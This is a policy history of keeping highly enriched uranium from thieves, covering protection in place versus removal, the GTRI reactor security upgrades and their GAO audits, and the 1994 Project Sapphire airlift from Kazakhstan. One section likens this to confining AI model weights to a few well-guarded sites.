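# Removing Dangerous Material Instead of Protecting It in Place, from Uranium to AI Model Weights

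## Weapons-usable uranium, model weights, and two ways to keep them from thieves

A government that wants to keep thieves away from weapons-usable nuclear material at a poorly guarded site in another country has two broad choices. It can pay to secure the material where it is with vaults, alarms and guards, which is called protection in place, or it can pay to ship the material somewhere safer outside that country, which is called removal. Repatriation is removal to the country that first supplied the material, usually the United States or Russia. Since the 1990s the United States and its partners have used both protection in place and removal, mostly with uranium and mostly at civilian research reactors. The state or body that pays is the donor, and the state or operator that has the material is the holder.

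The donor cannot impose either choice. Each state is responsible for security at its own reactors, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for the US Congress, noted in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) that partner countries may decline American or international help.

### What makes uranium usable in a weapon

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of an element with a particular atomic weight) whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium with 20 percent or more uranium-235 is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which can be used in a nuclear weapon. Below 20 percent it is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which governments do not consider usable in one. Most commercial power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched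 to about 90 percent is weapons-grade, meaning a bomb-maker would not have to enrich it further.

Enrichment takes large, specialized plants, so an existing stock of HEU is worth stealing. Reversing the process is much easier. An operator mixes the HEU with depleted uranium, natural uranium or LEU until the share of uranium-235 falls below 20 percent. Plutonium separated from used reactor fuel also works in a weapon, and several HEU programs cover plutonium too.

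### How HEU reached civilian sites

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. The largest reach about 250 megawatts, compared with some 3,000 for a typical commercial power reactor. The United States began supplying them to other countries in 1953 under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, and the Soviet Union helped several nations build reactors of their own. Recipients promised in return not to develop nuclear weapons.

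The American reactors ran on LEU at first. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a separate audit with the same main title, many operators later switched to HEU because the LEU fuels then available could not produce the conditions researchers wanted. HEU fuel also lasted longer, so operators refueled less often and paid less over time. American exports of HEU peaked at nearly three tons a year in the late 1960s and fell to a few tens of kilograms or less by the early 1990s, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). India's 1974 nuclear test did much to change opinion, and afterward Washington and Moscow both started programs against the misuse of HEU at civilian sites. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials have given more weight to terrorists as the possible thieves.

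By then the fuel had spread widely. Forty-one countries have taken part in the program that returns American-supplied research reactor fuel to the United States. Many of the reactor sites had not been designed with theft in mind, and quite a few were on university or industrial premises. The quantities were small compared with military stocks. In 2015, GAO cited an estimate of roughly 780,000 kilograms of HEU outside the United States, more than 617,000 of it in Russia. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies put the HEU eligible for return to the United States at about 5,000 kilograms.

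Counts of the reactors themselves vary. In 2009 the US government counted about 165 operating research reactors that used HEU. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) lists 74 civilian reactors that used HEU or planned to. It lists only 28 that had shut down or converted since 2009, far too few to explain the gap, so the two counts must cover different sets of reactors. Comparing them would exaggerate the progress.

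### The 25-kilogram figure

American officials and auditors often treat 25 kilograms of HEU as enough for a bomb, and GAO wrote in 2009 that as little as that would be enough. The number comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which a state could enrich further.

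*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) argues against reading these values as minimums. They allow for the material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, and they are not critical masses, the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore points out that the IAEA also has a practical reason to keep its values, since halving the plutonium figure would require it to inspect about twice as often, and its member states already disagree about money.

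Because the figure refers to uranium-235, the weight of metal needed depends on enrichment. It takes about 28 kilograms of HEU to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope at 90 percent enrichment, and 125 kilograms at 20 percent. Public claims tend to ignore this difference. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that handles nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, equated 3,400 kilograms of HEU and plutonium with more than 135 bombs in its fact sheet *GTRI* (2012). That is about 25 kilograms a bomb for both metals at any enrichment, which is convenient for describing progress but does not give the number of weapons that thieves could have built.

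### Protection categories and "self-protecting" fuel

How much security a site needs depends on what it holds. The IAEA first published recommendations on physical protection in 1972 and issued an expanded version in 1975 as a document known as INFCIRC/225. The agency has revised that document five times, and Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, discusses what the next revision should change. States do not have to follow it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however, licenses American exports of nuclear material only if the recipient's security is at least comparable, and it has copied the IAEA's table of categories into its own rules as NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*. For fresh fuel, meaning fuel that no reactor has yet used, the uranium thresholds are these:

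| Fresh uranium | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU (20 percent or more) | 5 kg or more | more than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | more than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| LEU, 10 to under 20 percent | none | 10 kg or more | more than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
| LEU, above natural but under 10 percent | none | none | 10 kg or more |

All masses are of uranium-235. Category I carries the strictest recommended measures and applies to any site with at least a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantity of HEU. No amount of LEU puts a site in Category I, so a reactor that switches to LEU can leave the category for good once its old fuel is gone.

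Spent fuel, which a reactor has already used, often still contains a good deal of HEU. It also contains fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, which would give a large dose of radiation to a thief who handled the fuel without heavy shielding. The IAEA's guidelines therefore let a state drop spent fuel one category, for instance from I to II, if its unshielded dose rate exceeds 100 rad per hour at one meter. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation.) Fuel above this threshold is called "self-protecting".

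The protection wears off as the fission products decay. Pond and Matos (1995), in *Photon Dose Rates from Spent Fuel Assemblies with Relation to Self-Protection*, calculated how long it lasts for a common type of research reactor fuel. They modeled assemblies 60 centimeters long and roughly 8 across, so small that radiation is an important barrier to theft. In one example, an assembly starts with 280 grams of uranium-235 and the reactor burns 40 percent of it. The assembly then stays above the threshold for about six to nine years after removal, depending on how intensely the reactor ran. If the reactor burns 60 percent, the period is 15 to more than 20 years. The assembly with 40 percent burned still contains 168 grams of uranium-235, so thirty of them contain just over 5 kilograms. A site that only stores old fuel can therefore need stronger security than it did on the day its reactor stopped.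 The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Research Reactors Fueled by Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU)* (2004) described closed reactors that still held spent HEU fuel, which in many cases was no longer radioactive enough to deter theft.

The threshold itself is also disputed. At 100 rad per hour, someone who spends several minutes next to the fuel absorbs too small a dose to be incapacitated immediately. Critics have argued since 2001 that this does little to deter attackers who are willing to suffer long-term injury or die. IAEA (2024) lists concerns about self-protection among the reasons for the 2011 fifth revision of the guidelines. That revision kept the 100-rad rule but lets states assign a different category if their circumstances call for it.

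### Four options and the bodies behind them

Donors have worked with four options, two of which change the material or the need for it and leave the question of location open.

Protecting material in place means installing vaults, barriers, sensors and alarms at the site and training its guards. The equipment needs maintenance for as long as the material stays.

Removal means shipping the material out. Fresh HEU bound for the United States generally goes to the Y-12 complex near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and spent HEU goes to Idaho or South Carolina. Fuel of Soviet origin usually goes to Russia. Project Sapphire, an early removal, took HEU out of Kazakhstan in 1994.

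Converting a reactor or isotope plant means changing it to run on LEU. This ends its demand for new HEU but leaves the existing HEU on site, so a full conversion includes removing the old fuel.

Down-blending dilutes HEU into LEU. Operators can do it in the holder's country or after removal, as Russia does with the fresh HEU fuel it takes back.

American officials did not regard the four as equal. GAO found in 2009 that the program to upgrade security at foreign research reactors used the upgrades to keep the fuel safe until conversion and removal could provide a permanent solution.

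The Department of Energy and NNSA did most of the American work. In May 2004 they began the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI), which combined separate efforts for civilian sites to develop LEU fuel, convert reactors, and return American and Soviet-origin fuel. In 2005 GTRI also took in the reactor security program, which dated from 1993. GTRI worked alongside a larger program, Material Protection, Control and Accounting, which had installed security systems in Russia and other former Soviet states since 1995 and also verified the down-blending of Russian HEU. The Department of Defense had its own threat reduction program. According to GAO, American agencies spent about $2 billion in 2014 dollars on securing nuclear material and on related work such as training from April 2009 to December 2013. GTRI accounted for $553 million of it, and Material Protection, Control and Accounting for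 about $1.1 billion.

In January 2015 the Department of Energy reorganized and moved functions of both programs to two new offices: the Office of Material Management and Minimization, which took over conversion and removal, and the Office of Global Material Security. GTRI no longer exists under that name, but much of its work continued.

Russia holds by far the largest stock of HEU outside the United States, received American money to guard it, and, under an agreement of May 2004, takes back fuel that the Soviet Union supplied to other countries. The IAEA writes the protection guidelines, sends advisory missions to states that ask for them, and supports removals. It also keeps records of nuclear material in 179 countries but does not share them with other governments, so a donor has to use its own export files and site visits to find the vulnerable material.

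### Model weights

The artificial intelligence (AI) model behind a chatbot computes an output from an input and a very large set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training, a long and expensive computation, sets the weights, which are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, often keep theirs secret and sell remote access instead, so customers can use the model without receiving the weights. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the files escapes these controls and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy. A hostile government could also use a stolen model to skip years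 of research spending.

Developers run their models in many data centers, some of which may belong to other companies or be in other countries, and each site that stores the weights gives thieves another target. A developer or government can require stronger security at every site, or it can confine the weights to a few heavily guarded sites and let everyone else use the model remotely. Some existing rules and proposals on where weights may be stored lean toward the second approach, which is comparable to removing HEU from a site. For model weights, removal would mean deleting the copy at a weaker site and giving its users remote access to the model at a stronger one.

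## What donors installed to protect reactors in place, and what auditors found

Outside the former Soviet Union, the United States paid to secure foreign research reactors through its Global Research Reactor Security program. The program, which became part of GTRI, served countries that needed help and weren't covered by the Department of Energy's other programs. By 2009 it covered 22 reactors in 16 countries, including Chile, Jamaica, Serbia and Vietnam. Eighteen had HEU when the work began. The other four, in Indonesia and Peru, ran on LEU, but NNSA worried about sabotage there because terrorists were active in the region or American installations were nearby.

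### How a project ran

NNSA prioritized sites by the type and amount of material they held, how vulnerable they were, how serious the threat was in that country, and whether anything of strategic value lay nearby. It relied on Sandia National Laboratories, a contractor-run government laboratory, for the technical work.

Projects began with NNSA and Sandia staff assessing how much nuclear material the site had, what kind it was, where the operator kept it, and where security was weak. They could often build on earlier IAEA reviews, which had covered 14 of the reactors that received American upgrades. When a government could not make the improvements the IAEA recommended, the agency would suggest asking the American program for help.

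The designers then planned for a design basis threat, which is an official estimate of how many attackers a site's guards may face and how those attackers may be equipped. If the host government had written one for its nuclear sites, the project used it. Otherwise the project used one that NNSA had developed from the IAEA's guidelines. The estimate matters because doors and alarms that would stop a few burglars may not stop a larger group with explosives.

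*Sandia National Laboratories Support for NNSA Global Threat Reduction Projects* (Barber, 2006) describes how Sandia drew up a concept, put it through peer review, took it to NNSA for approval and negotiated it with the host site. A contractor produced cost estimates and working drawings only after these steps.

Sandia generally hired a local security company to buy and install the equipment, and required regular status reports from the company and the reactor's operator. The company tested its own work, Sandia evaluated how well the system performed, and the reactor's staff learned to use it. NNSA, Sandia and the operator then inspected the finished system together.

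The equipment was fairly conventional. GAO saw new reinforced vaults for HEU fuel, motion sensors, security cameras, and steel doors with magnetic locks that had replaced glass ones. It also saw fortified central alarm stations, where guards could watch the cameras and call for help. The IAEA sometimes added equipment too. At one reactor where NNSA had improved the alarm station and installed sensors and cameras, the IAEA planned to put an X-ray machine and a metal detector at the entrance.

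The last step was handing over upkeep. NNSA bought warranty and maintenance contracts for many of the new systems, and in return the government or operator promised in writing to pay for maintenance after those contracts expired.

### Alert and notify, or denial

All this equipment served a strategy known as "alert and notify", in which the guards on site do not have to defeat attackers alone. Sensors detect an intrusion, guards in the alarm station call for outside police or troops, and doors and vaults slow the intruders down. The strategy works only if the outside force arrives before the intruders break through the barriers and is strong enough to defeat them.

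A "denial" strategy relies entirely on a site's own guards, aided by its security system, to detect, delay and defeat attackers before they reach their target. This is expensive, and the United States uses it mainly where there are nuclear weapons or important weapon components. A university with a small reactor would struggle to pay for such a force.

Even well-funded guard forces can fall short. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009) reports that in April 2008, Department of Energy inspectors found significant weaknesses at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, above all in the guard force's ability to protect weapons-grade material. NNSA was already planning to move most of that material elsewhere.

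Alert and notify costs far less, but it leaves much of a reactor's security to police who do not work there and may never have met the donor.

### What it cost

By August 2009 NNSA had upgraded 18 of the 22 reactors for about $8 million, an average of less than $450,000 each. It expected to spend another $6 million before it finished in 2010. These sums are small for nuclear security work. GAO calculated that the Departments of Energy and Defense had spent more than $2.2 billion through fiscal year 2006 on security upgrades and other help at sites in Russia and elsewhere. That work covered nuclear warheads as well as material, so the comparison shows the difference in scale but not which program gave better value.

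Some sites cost far more than the average. At one reactor that GAO visited, NNSA had spent $760,000 without bringing the site up to the IAEA's guidelines, and planned to spend another $650,000 to do so. It also set aside $378,000 for several years of upkeep, which brought the total to nearly $1.8 million. NNSA's spending understates the full cost, because host governments sometimes contributed too. The Czech Republic spent $800,000 on security at one of its reactors, a tenth of what NNSA had spent on all 18.

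### The 2009 audit

At the request of a House subcommittee, GAO spent a year examining whether the upgrades worked. Its auditors visited five of the 22 reactors, one each in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Romania and Serbia. They chose reactors that still used or stored HEU, and considered when NNSA had completed its work. Four had received their upgrades and the fifth was still getting them. At each site the auditors asked managers, guards, police and regulators a standard set of questions, and compared what they saw with the IAEA's guidelines. They did not choose the sites at random, and GAO warned that the results could not be generalized to the whole program.

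All four completed reactors had sensors on every entrance, infrared motion detectors in nuclear material storage areas, and an alarm station staffed at all times. GAO concluded that these sites generally met the guidelines, but it also found weaknesses at four of the five reactors that could undermine the new equipment. It did not say which countries had which weaknesses.

Two reactors had held no emergency exercises with the outside forces that would have to help them, and one of them had no formal plan for dealing with an attempted theft. These gaps matter a great deal under alert and notify, which depends on those forces to stop the thieves.

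Other weaknesses involved people allowed on site. Staff at one reactor did not search visitors or their bags before letting them into areas with nuclear material. At another, nobody searched vehicles entering or leaving. A third did no background checks on people who worked near the material. One operator did not take regular inventories of its HEU and did not know exactly how much spent fuel it had, partly because leaking fuel had contaminated the storage pool. Vaults and alarms are of limited use against employees with authorized access, and a site that does not count its fuel may not notice that some is missing. NNSA officials said the operator would take an inventory when it prepared the fuel for shipment to its country of origin.

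GAO also found gaps in the physical barriers. One site was not using the heavy covers that should have been over its fuel pools, which only a crane can move. NNSA officials replied that the covers were not part of the security system. But at another reactor, which had wooden entrance doors about an inch thick, NNSA had refused to pay for steel doors because it judged that the concrete covers over the pool protected the fuel well enough. It is hard to see why NNSA would count the covers as security at one site but not at the other.

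Officials in one country told GAO that the national regulator had written no safety and security regulations, and that the country had no laws to ensure the secure operation of nuclear facilities. Under the guidelines, such laws should provide for licensing, inspections and emergency exercises.

Five reactors are a small sample, but a separate GAO audit in 2011 also found security problems. It reviewed 55 visits that US teams made from 1994 through 2010 to check security in countries holding US nuclear material. The teams found that security met international guidelines about half the time. The agencies had not promptly revisited the sites that failed or made a systematic effort to visit the countries with the most dangerous quantities. The visits covered more than the 22 reactors, so they are weak evidence of how well the upgrades worked, but they suggest that poor security was common.

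Meeting the guidelines may not be enough either. In a broader assessment of nuclear security around the world, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, reported that nearly all the HEU research reactors that had fallen short of the IAEA's recommendations now had upgrades (NTI, 2008). It judged that most of these upgrades would not stop attackers as capable as terrorists and criminals had already shown themselves to be. These were the author's estimates, not the results of inspections. They are compatible with GAO's findings because GAO checked the sites against written guidelines, while NTI considered whether they could withstand a real attack.

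### Why the vaults arrived without the procedures

Most of the problems GAO found were procedural. The program had concentrated on electronics, doors and vaults at foreign reactors and had not checked whether plans, procedures and regulations met the guidelines. Barber's outline includes operating procedures and response forces only in the final phase, alongside spare parts and maintenance contracts.

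Hardware is also easier for a donor to provide. A company can build a vault in a few months, and an inspector can confirm that it is there. A rule about searching visitors works only if the guards follow it every day, even when the visitor is the director's friend. Police forces usually answer to a different ministry from the one that runs the reactor, and only the host country can pass a nuclear security law. NNSA could advise on all of these, but it had no authority over the people involved and no easy way to see what they did after its staff left.

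This does not fully excuse the program, because NNSA had done better in some places. At one of the five reactors, it had helped the managers write emergency plans, which they regularly practiced with everyone from local police to national assault teams. At reactors in the United States, where the program had begun working after GAO found potential weaknesses in 2008, it helped with procedures as well as equipment, training emergency responders and running table-top exercises in which they talked through an attack.

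NNSA accepted the criticism, and GAO later closed all three of its recommendations as implemented. In its follow-up, GAO credited NNSA with improving security at the Serbian, Hungarian and Czech reactors, working with response forces in Serbia and the Czech Republic, and running many table-top exercises, but it did not report any new visits to check this work. The evidence is weakest for the recommendation on national laws. GAO closed it because NNSA had started a program with the IAEA to help countries maintain their equipment and train their staff, and gave no example of a country that had passed a law.

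Training still covers coordination with outside responders. NNSA's *IAEA Guidance for Coordination of Security Response and Emergency Response* (2025), a module from a workshop on protecting research reactors against sabotage, explains how security forces and emergency services should divide responsibilities and work together.

### Keeping the equipment working

Sandia officials told GAO that there was no substitute for going back to see whether the equipment still worked. Such visits had led NNSA to plan new cameras, locks and emergency power at three of the already upgraded reactors in the audit. GAO found no specific plans for more visits after 2010. In a reply printed with the audit, NNSA said that only installation would stop that year and that support for upkeep would continue. It had given the IAEA $550,000 to start helping operators with maintenance, procedures and emergency plans,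 with trials at three reactors in 2009.

The much larger program in Russia had the same difficulty. Congress had set a deadline of January 2013 for Russia to take full responsibility for its American-funded security systems. GAO reported in December 2010 that NNSA was unlikely to meet this deadline, partly because the handover was slow, and suggested that Congress consider extending it.

### A temporary measure that needed permission

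The upgrades were a stopgap until conversion and removal, which NNSA's brochure *Global Threat Reduction Initiative* described as permanent threat reduction. GAO agreed, and called timely removal the most effective security improvement NNSA could make. By the time of the audit, four of the reactors that received upgrades, two in Romania and one each in Greece and Portugal, had already converted and no longer held any HEU. NNSA skipped some or all of the planned upgrades at a few other reactors because their fuel was about to be removed.

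Temporary protection still needed the host government's agreement, which could take years. Barber's November 2006 schedule had the last countries finishing in fiscal year 2008, but in August 2009 upgrades at four of the 22 reactors were still incomplete. One government took two years to decide whether to accept American money, then was slow to approve the design and let contractors onto the site. Work there ran as much as four years late, and some weaknesses that NNSA had identified as early as 2002 remained. Another country, which GAO did not name, turned down repeated offers over nine years, some of them made through the IAEA. NNSA was still concerned about known weaknesses at that reactor but could only ask again.

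Countries with larger stocks could be just as reluctant. South Africa let an IAEA team review its security after a break-in at its Pelindaba nuclear site, but as of 2008 it had declined to cooperate with the United States, according to NTI. GAO found that political sensitivities had limited NNSA's work in China and India to training, demonstration projects and exchanges of good practice, with no upgrades at nuclear sites. The Department of Energy set a goal of upgrading 43 buildings worldwide between April 2009 and December 2013, and missed it by 11. When GAO asked about this and other missed targets, officials cited political challenges, including access to key sites, and technical problems.

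## Project Sapphire and the other early removals

In 1993, Kazakh officials told a US diplomat that they wanted to get rid of weapons-grade uranium at a factory in the east of the country. The United States flew it to Tennessee in November 1994, in an operation code-named Project Sapphire. The American government had no procedure for such a removal, so officials improvised much of it. Kazakhstan had made the first approach, whereas later efforts to protect material in place often stalled because a government would not let the Americans in.

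### How submarine fuel came to be in Kazakhstan

The Ulba Metallurgical Plant stands in Ust-Kamenogorsk, an industrial city now called Oskemen. In Soviet times it made nearly half of the fuel pellets for Soviet-type power reactors. It also produced beryllium, a light metal used in aerospace and nuclear weapons. It secretly made HEU fuel for the Alfa submarines, much of it an alloy of uranium and beryllium.

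The submarine project ended in 1981 and the leftover uranium stayed where it was, according to *Project Sapphire*, a 2026 retelling by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Moscow does not seem to have asked for it back. Togzhan Kassenova, a historian of Kazakhstan's nuclear policy, thinks that top Russian officials may simply have forgotten it, or that the few who knew had moved to other jobs (Kassenova 2022, in *Project Sapphire*). Soviet accounting made forgetting easy, since the plant recorded its stock by hand in ledgers (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*).

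By 1993 Ulba had few orders, and its employees had gone months without pay. Kazakhstan had decided not to become a nuclear-armed state and was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. According to *Kazakh Nuclear Material Gets Safe Storage in US* (Porth, 1994), a report for the US government's news service, Kazakhstan's government wanted the uranium gone before the inspections began in December 1994.

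### An offer through the back door

In September 1993 Ulba's director, Vitalii Mette, a former officer on a Soviet nuclear submarine, contacted Andy Weber, who handled political and military affairs at the US embassy. They met in the office of a hunting equipment company, and later that day Mette also spoke to the ambassador, William Courtney. He told them that his plant had uranium, but not how much or how enriched it was. Kassenova writes that Kazakhstan's leaders had already decided to offer the material to the United States and deliberately chose an informal channel. In December a messenger from Mette handed Weber a note that gave the amount as 600 kilograms and the enrichment as 90 percent uranium-235.

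Other accounts of the first contact differ. *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, an article in Virginia's Manassas Journal Messenger that draws on interviews with several of the officials, reports that Weber first heard of Ulba from his mechanic. Janet Bogue, who joined the embassy in 1994, remembered that the Kazakh science minister confided in one of her colleagues after a day's skiing. In her interview, which Allegar excerpted for an oral history collection, she put the stock at 500 kilograms. Bogue arrived after the first meetings and probably heard about them secondhand. The mechanic may only have passed on an introduction. In every version, the Kazakhs raised the matter and wanted it handled quietly.

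The State Department urgently asked the embassy for more information, and then nothing happened for a month. Kassenova suggests that officials were preoccupied with Ukraine's nuclear weapons and North Korea's refusal of inspections, or did not know how to handle such an unfamiliar problem. Bogue recalled more bluntly that the government at first "wanted nothing to do with it". Officials thought the job would be expensive, wondered why Kazakhstan could not look after the uranium itself, and insisted that it could not be highly enriched. When embassy staff visited Washington, they pointed to Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and Afghanistan on a map and warned their superiors how a theft would look in the *Washington Post*.

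### Fifteen grams in glass vials

By the end of January 1994 Jeffrey Starr, a Pentagon official, had set up a small team from the military, the CIA, the State and Energy departments and the government's arms control agency. The team needed proof of what Ulba had. When Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, was in Washington that February, Courtney and Weber asked him in confidence to let an American expert examine the uranium, and he agreed.

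The released parts of the Clinton Library (1994) memorandum of Nazarbayev's February 14 meeting with President Clinton do not mention Ulba, but they record a related complaint. Nazarbayev told Clinton that Russia was not prepared to honor its commitment to compensate Kazakhstan for the HEU in the Soviet warheads on Kazakh territory, and that dismantling the warheads depended on this compensation. Since he expected Moscow not to pay for that HEU, he had good reason to offer the HEU at Ulba to someone else.

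Weber went to Ulba in March with Elwood Gift, a nuclear engineer from the Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee. They found containers full of metal rods behind a door with an old-fashioned padlock. A worker ran a file along one rod, and it threw off sparks. The two men took eight solid samples and three solutions in small glass vials, with less than 15 grams of uranium in all. The samples traveled by diplomatic pouch so that American customs officers would not inspect them.

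The laboratory at Y-12 in Oak Ridge measured the isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight. *Analysis of HEU Samples from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant* (Gift, 1994) reported an average of 89.62 percent uranium-235, very close to what Ulba had declared. The samples also contained a little uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so the Soviet enrichment plants had probably used some uranium recovered from reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

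Gift also determined that Y-12 could take tons of this material. It contained traces of plutonium, but too little to be a significant danger to workers. Beryllium, which is toxic, was the only trace metal that worried him.

### Guard it, return it or take it

Starr's team considered leaving the uranium at Ulba and paying for better security, as the United States later did at many foreign research reactors, but quickly dropped the idea. Two articles based on interviews with Starr give different reasons. In the Manassas account, guarding Ulba was the cheap option, but the team rejected it because nobody could tell what would become of Kazakhstan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), the upgrades would have required a huge investment followed by regular upkeep payments, which Kazakhstan could not afford.

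The two may be easier to reconcile than they look, since a system that is cheap to install can be expensive to maintain for decades. Starr's other point, that the United States would never have been quite sure the uranium was secure, applies whatever the cost.

Accounts differ on how well Kazakhstan was guarding the uranium. Starr said that the Kazakhs had done what they could with locks, gates and militiamen with dogs, but that a determined terrorist team or a well-armed criminal gang could probably have broken in. William Perry, the defense secretary, told reporters that Kazakhstan had guarded the uranium properly, though doing so was a great drain on the country's resources, according to the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1994). Perry was speaking with the Kazakh ambassador beside him, and in the same briefing he called concern about security the driving factor for both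 governments. Starr's description fits better with the padlock and the handwritten ledgers.

Some American officials would have preferred to send the uranium to Russia, which would have spared Washington the legal, financial and logistical trouble of taking it. Russia was not interested, so the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, decided to bring the uranium to Oak Ridge. Kazakh ministers later said that Moscow had refused to buy the material because it was "nuclear waste" (Laumulin, 1995, *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies*).

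### Finding the money and a place to put it

The obvious source of money was the Nunn-Lugar program, which Congress had created in 1991 to help former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. But the law did not specifically authorize the Pentagon to buy nuclear material and bring it to the United States, and each proposed use of the money required long consultations with lawyers. In the end, Defense and Energy each paid for their own part of the operation, and the State Department reimbursed Ulba for the uranium. Perry put the cost of the airlift at about $3 million. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, could not yet give a total for her department.

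Storage was technically simple but politically harder. O'Leary said the shipment would take up 0.11 percent of the space available at Y-12. The National Environmental Policy Act required the Department of Energy to assess how the shipment might affect people near Oak Ridge and publish the result. Starr feared that publication would alert thieves or tempt a worker at Ulba to steal some uranium while it was still there, so his team left the amount of material and its chemistry out of the document.

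Tennessee was also about to elect a governor, two senators and nine members of the House of Representatives. Officials worried that a candidate in a close race would make an issue of foreign bomb material coming to the state. In August O'Leary took the risk of briefing the candidates and state and local officials in confidence. None of them leaked it. The public, including people who lived near Y-12, learned of the shipment only after it arrived.

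O'Leary said that workers who handled the shielded containers would receive about 15 millirem of radiation, compared with 170 from ordinary life, and that neighbors would receive a tenth of one millirem. The assessment also allowed for foreign material to take up as much as 10 percent of Y-12's storage space, but O'Leary said that the department expected no more shipments and had only planned for the possibility.

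These arguments took most of 1994. Starr had meant to begin by the end of the summer, but Clinton did not sign the order until October 7, about thirteen months after Mette first approached Weber. Laura Holgate, who worked on the project at the Pentagon, said the government should be ashamed of itself. Courtney was more forgiving because nobody had done anything like it before.

### Telling Moscow without asking

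Everyone involved agreed that Russia had to know something. The planes would probably have to cross its airspace, and as the Soviet Union's legal successor it might claim the uranium. But the more Moscow knew, the greater the chance that a corrupt official would sell the information. Consulting Russia could also insult Kazakhstan, which wanted a deal with the United States alone.

The first inquiries went badly when a junior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry asked for a share of whatever Kazakhstan was paid. Vice President Gore then wrote to the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, saying in general terms that Kazakhstan had asked for help in keeping nuclear material safe. The drafters worded the letter carefully so that nobody could read it as a request for permission. Nazarbayev telephoned the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who told him that Russia would not interfere.

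Afterward a spokesman for the Russian ministry claimed that the Americans could have removed only about 194 kilograms, all of it unsuitable for weapons without costly processing. Laumulin, a researcher at a Kazakh government institute, thought Moscow was trying to save face. He added that if Russian officials had known what was at Ulba and still turned it down, it was fair to doubt whether Russia could meet its nonproliferation obligations.

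### What Kazakhstan was paid

Neither government has published the price, and according to Starr, Kazakhstan asked for secrecy. Nunn-Lugar money could cover the market value of the uranium, but the Kazakhs wanted more. When the Americans offered help through existing aid programs, one Kazakh official objected, "You're giving me what I already have." The United States eventually assembled a $20 million aid package, according to the Manassas newspaper. The package mostly enlarged existing programs, and it included help with export controls, patrol boats for the Caspian Sea and jobs for nuclear workers.

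Other estimates vary widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile gives $10 million to $20 million in cash and goods, and Laumulin gives $15 million to $30 million. A Pentagon source told a reporter for Time's *Arms Control* that the total was about $100 million, several times any other estimate, but the source may have counted aid that Kazakhstan was due to receive anyway for dismantling Soviet missiles. A total between $10 million and $30 million seems more likely.

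More is known about the goods, which had all arrived by August 1997. They included 102 computers, 80 printers, 20 cameras, patrol vehicles, minivans, four buses and medical supplies. Kassenova also mentions equipment for guarding and accounting for the material that remained at Ulba, and help for medical facilities at the plant and in the region around Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons.

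Serious negotiation over the package began only after the uranium had reached the United States. Starr took this as a sign of trust. It also meant Kazakhstan gave up its main bargaining chip before it knew what it would get in return.

### Four weeks of repackaging

The uranium could not be shipped as it was. It lay in 1,032 containers of various shapes and sizes, as metal chunks, oxide pellets, rods of uranium-beryllium alloy, contaminated graphite blocks and production residues. Some of it was damp and corrosive. The beryllium was a particular problem because it reflects neutrons back into the uranium, so a smaller amount of uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The share of beryllium also varied from batch to batch. Alex Riedy, who led the technical team, had his staff calculate how much beryllium each package could safely hold.

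Over the summer the team practiced at Oak Ridge in a mock-up of the Ulba warehouse. According to the declassified *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, 31 people went to Kazakhstan. Twenty-five were technicians from Martin Marietta, the contractor that ran Y-12. The others were a doctor, a communications specialist and four people from the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, most of them interpreters. Three C-5s, the largest transport planes in the US Air Force, flew them in on October 9 and 10 with their own heaters, generators, food and laboratory.

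Technicians began repackaging the uranium on October 14 and finished on November 11, working 12 hours a day, six days a week, in an unheated hall. Using gloves fixed to the wall of a sealed box, they sampled and weighed the uranium, dried it in ovens and sealed it in small cans. They packed the cans into 448 steel drums. Some accounts mention 1,300 or 1,400 containers and others fewer than 500 because some writers counted the cans and others the drums.

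The after-action report praises the technicians' skill but is harshly critical of the rest of the operation. Some technicians phoned home over the local network and discussed classified work in the hotel, where foreigners could hear. No one with enough experience was in overall charge of Riedy's technical operation, and there was no secure line to the embassy. A plant employee whom the Americans found hostile took two of them, both wearing respirators, into a building where uranium and beryllium were burning in a process container. The report recommends stricter medical checks, better security briefings and an experienced mission commander to supervise the technical leader.

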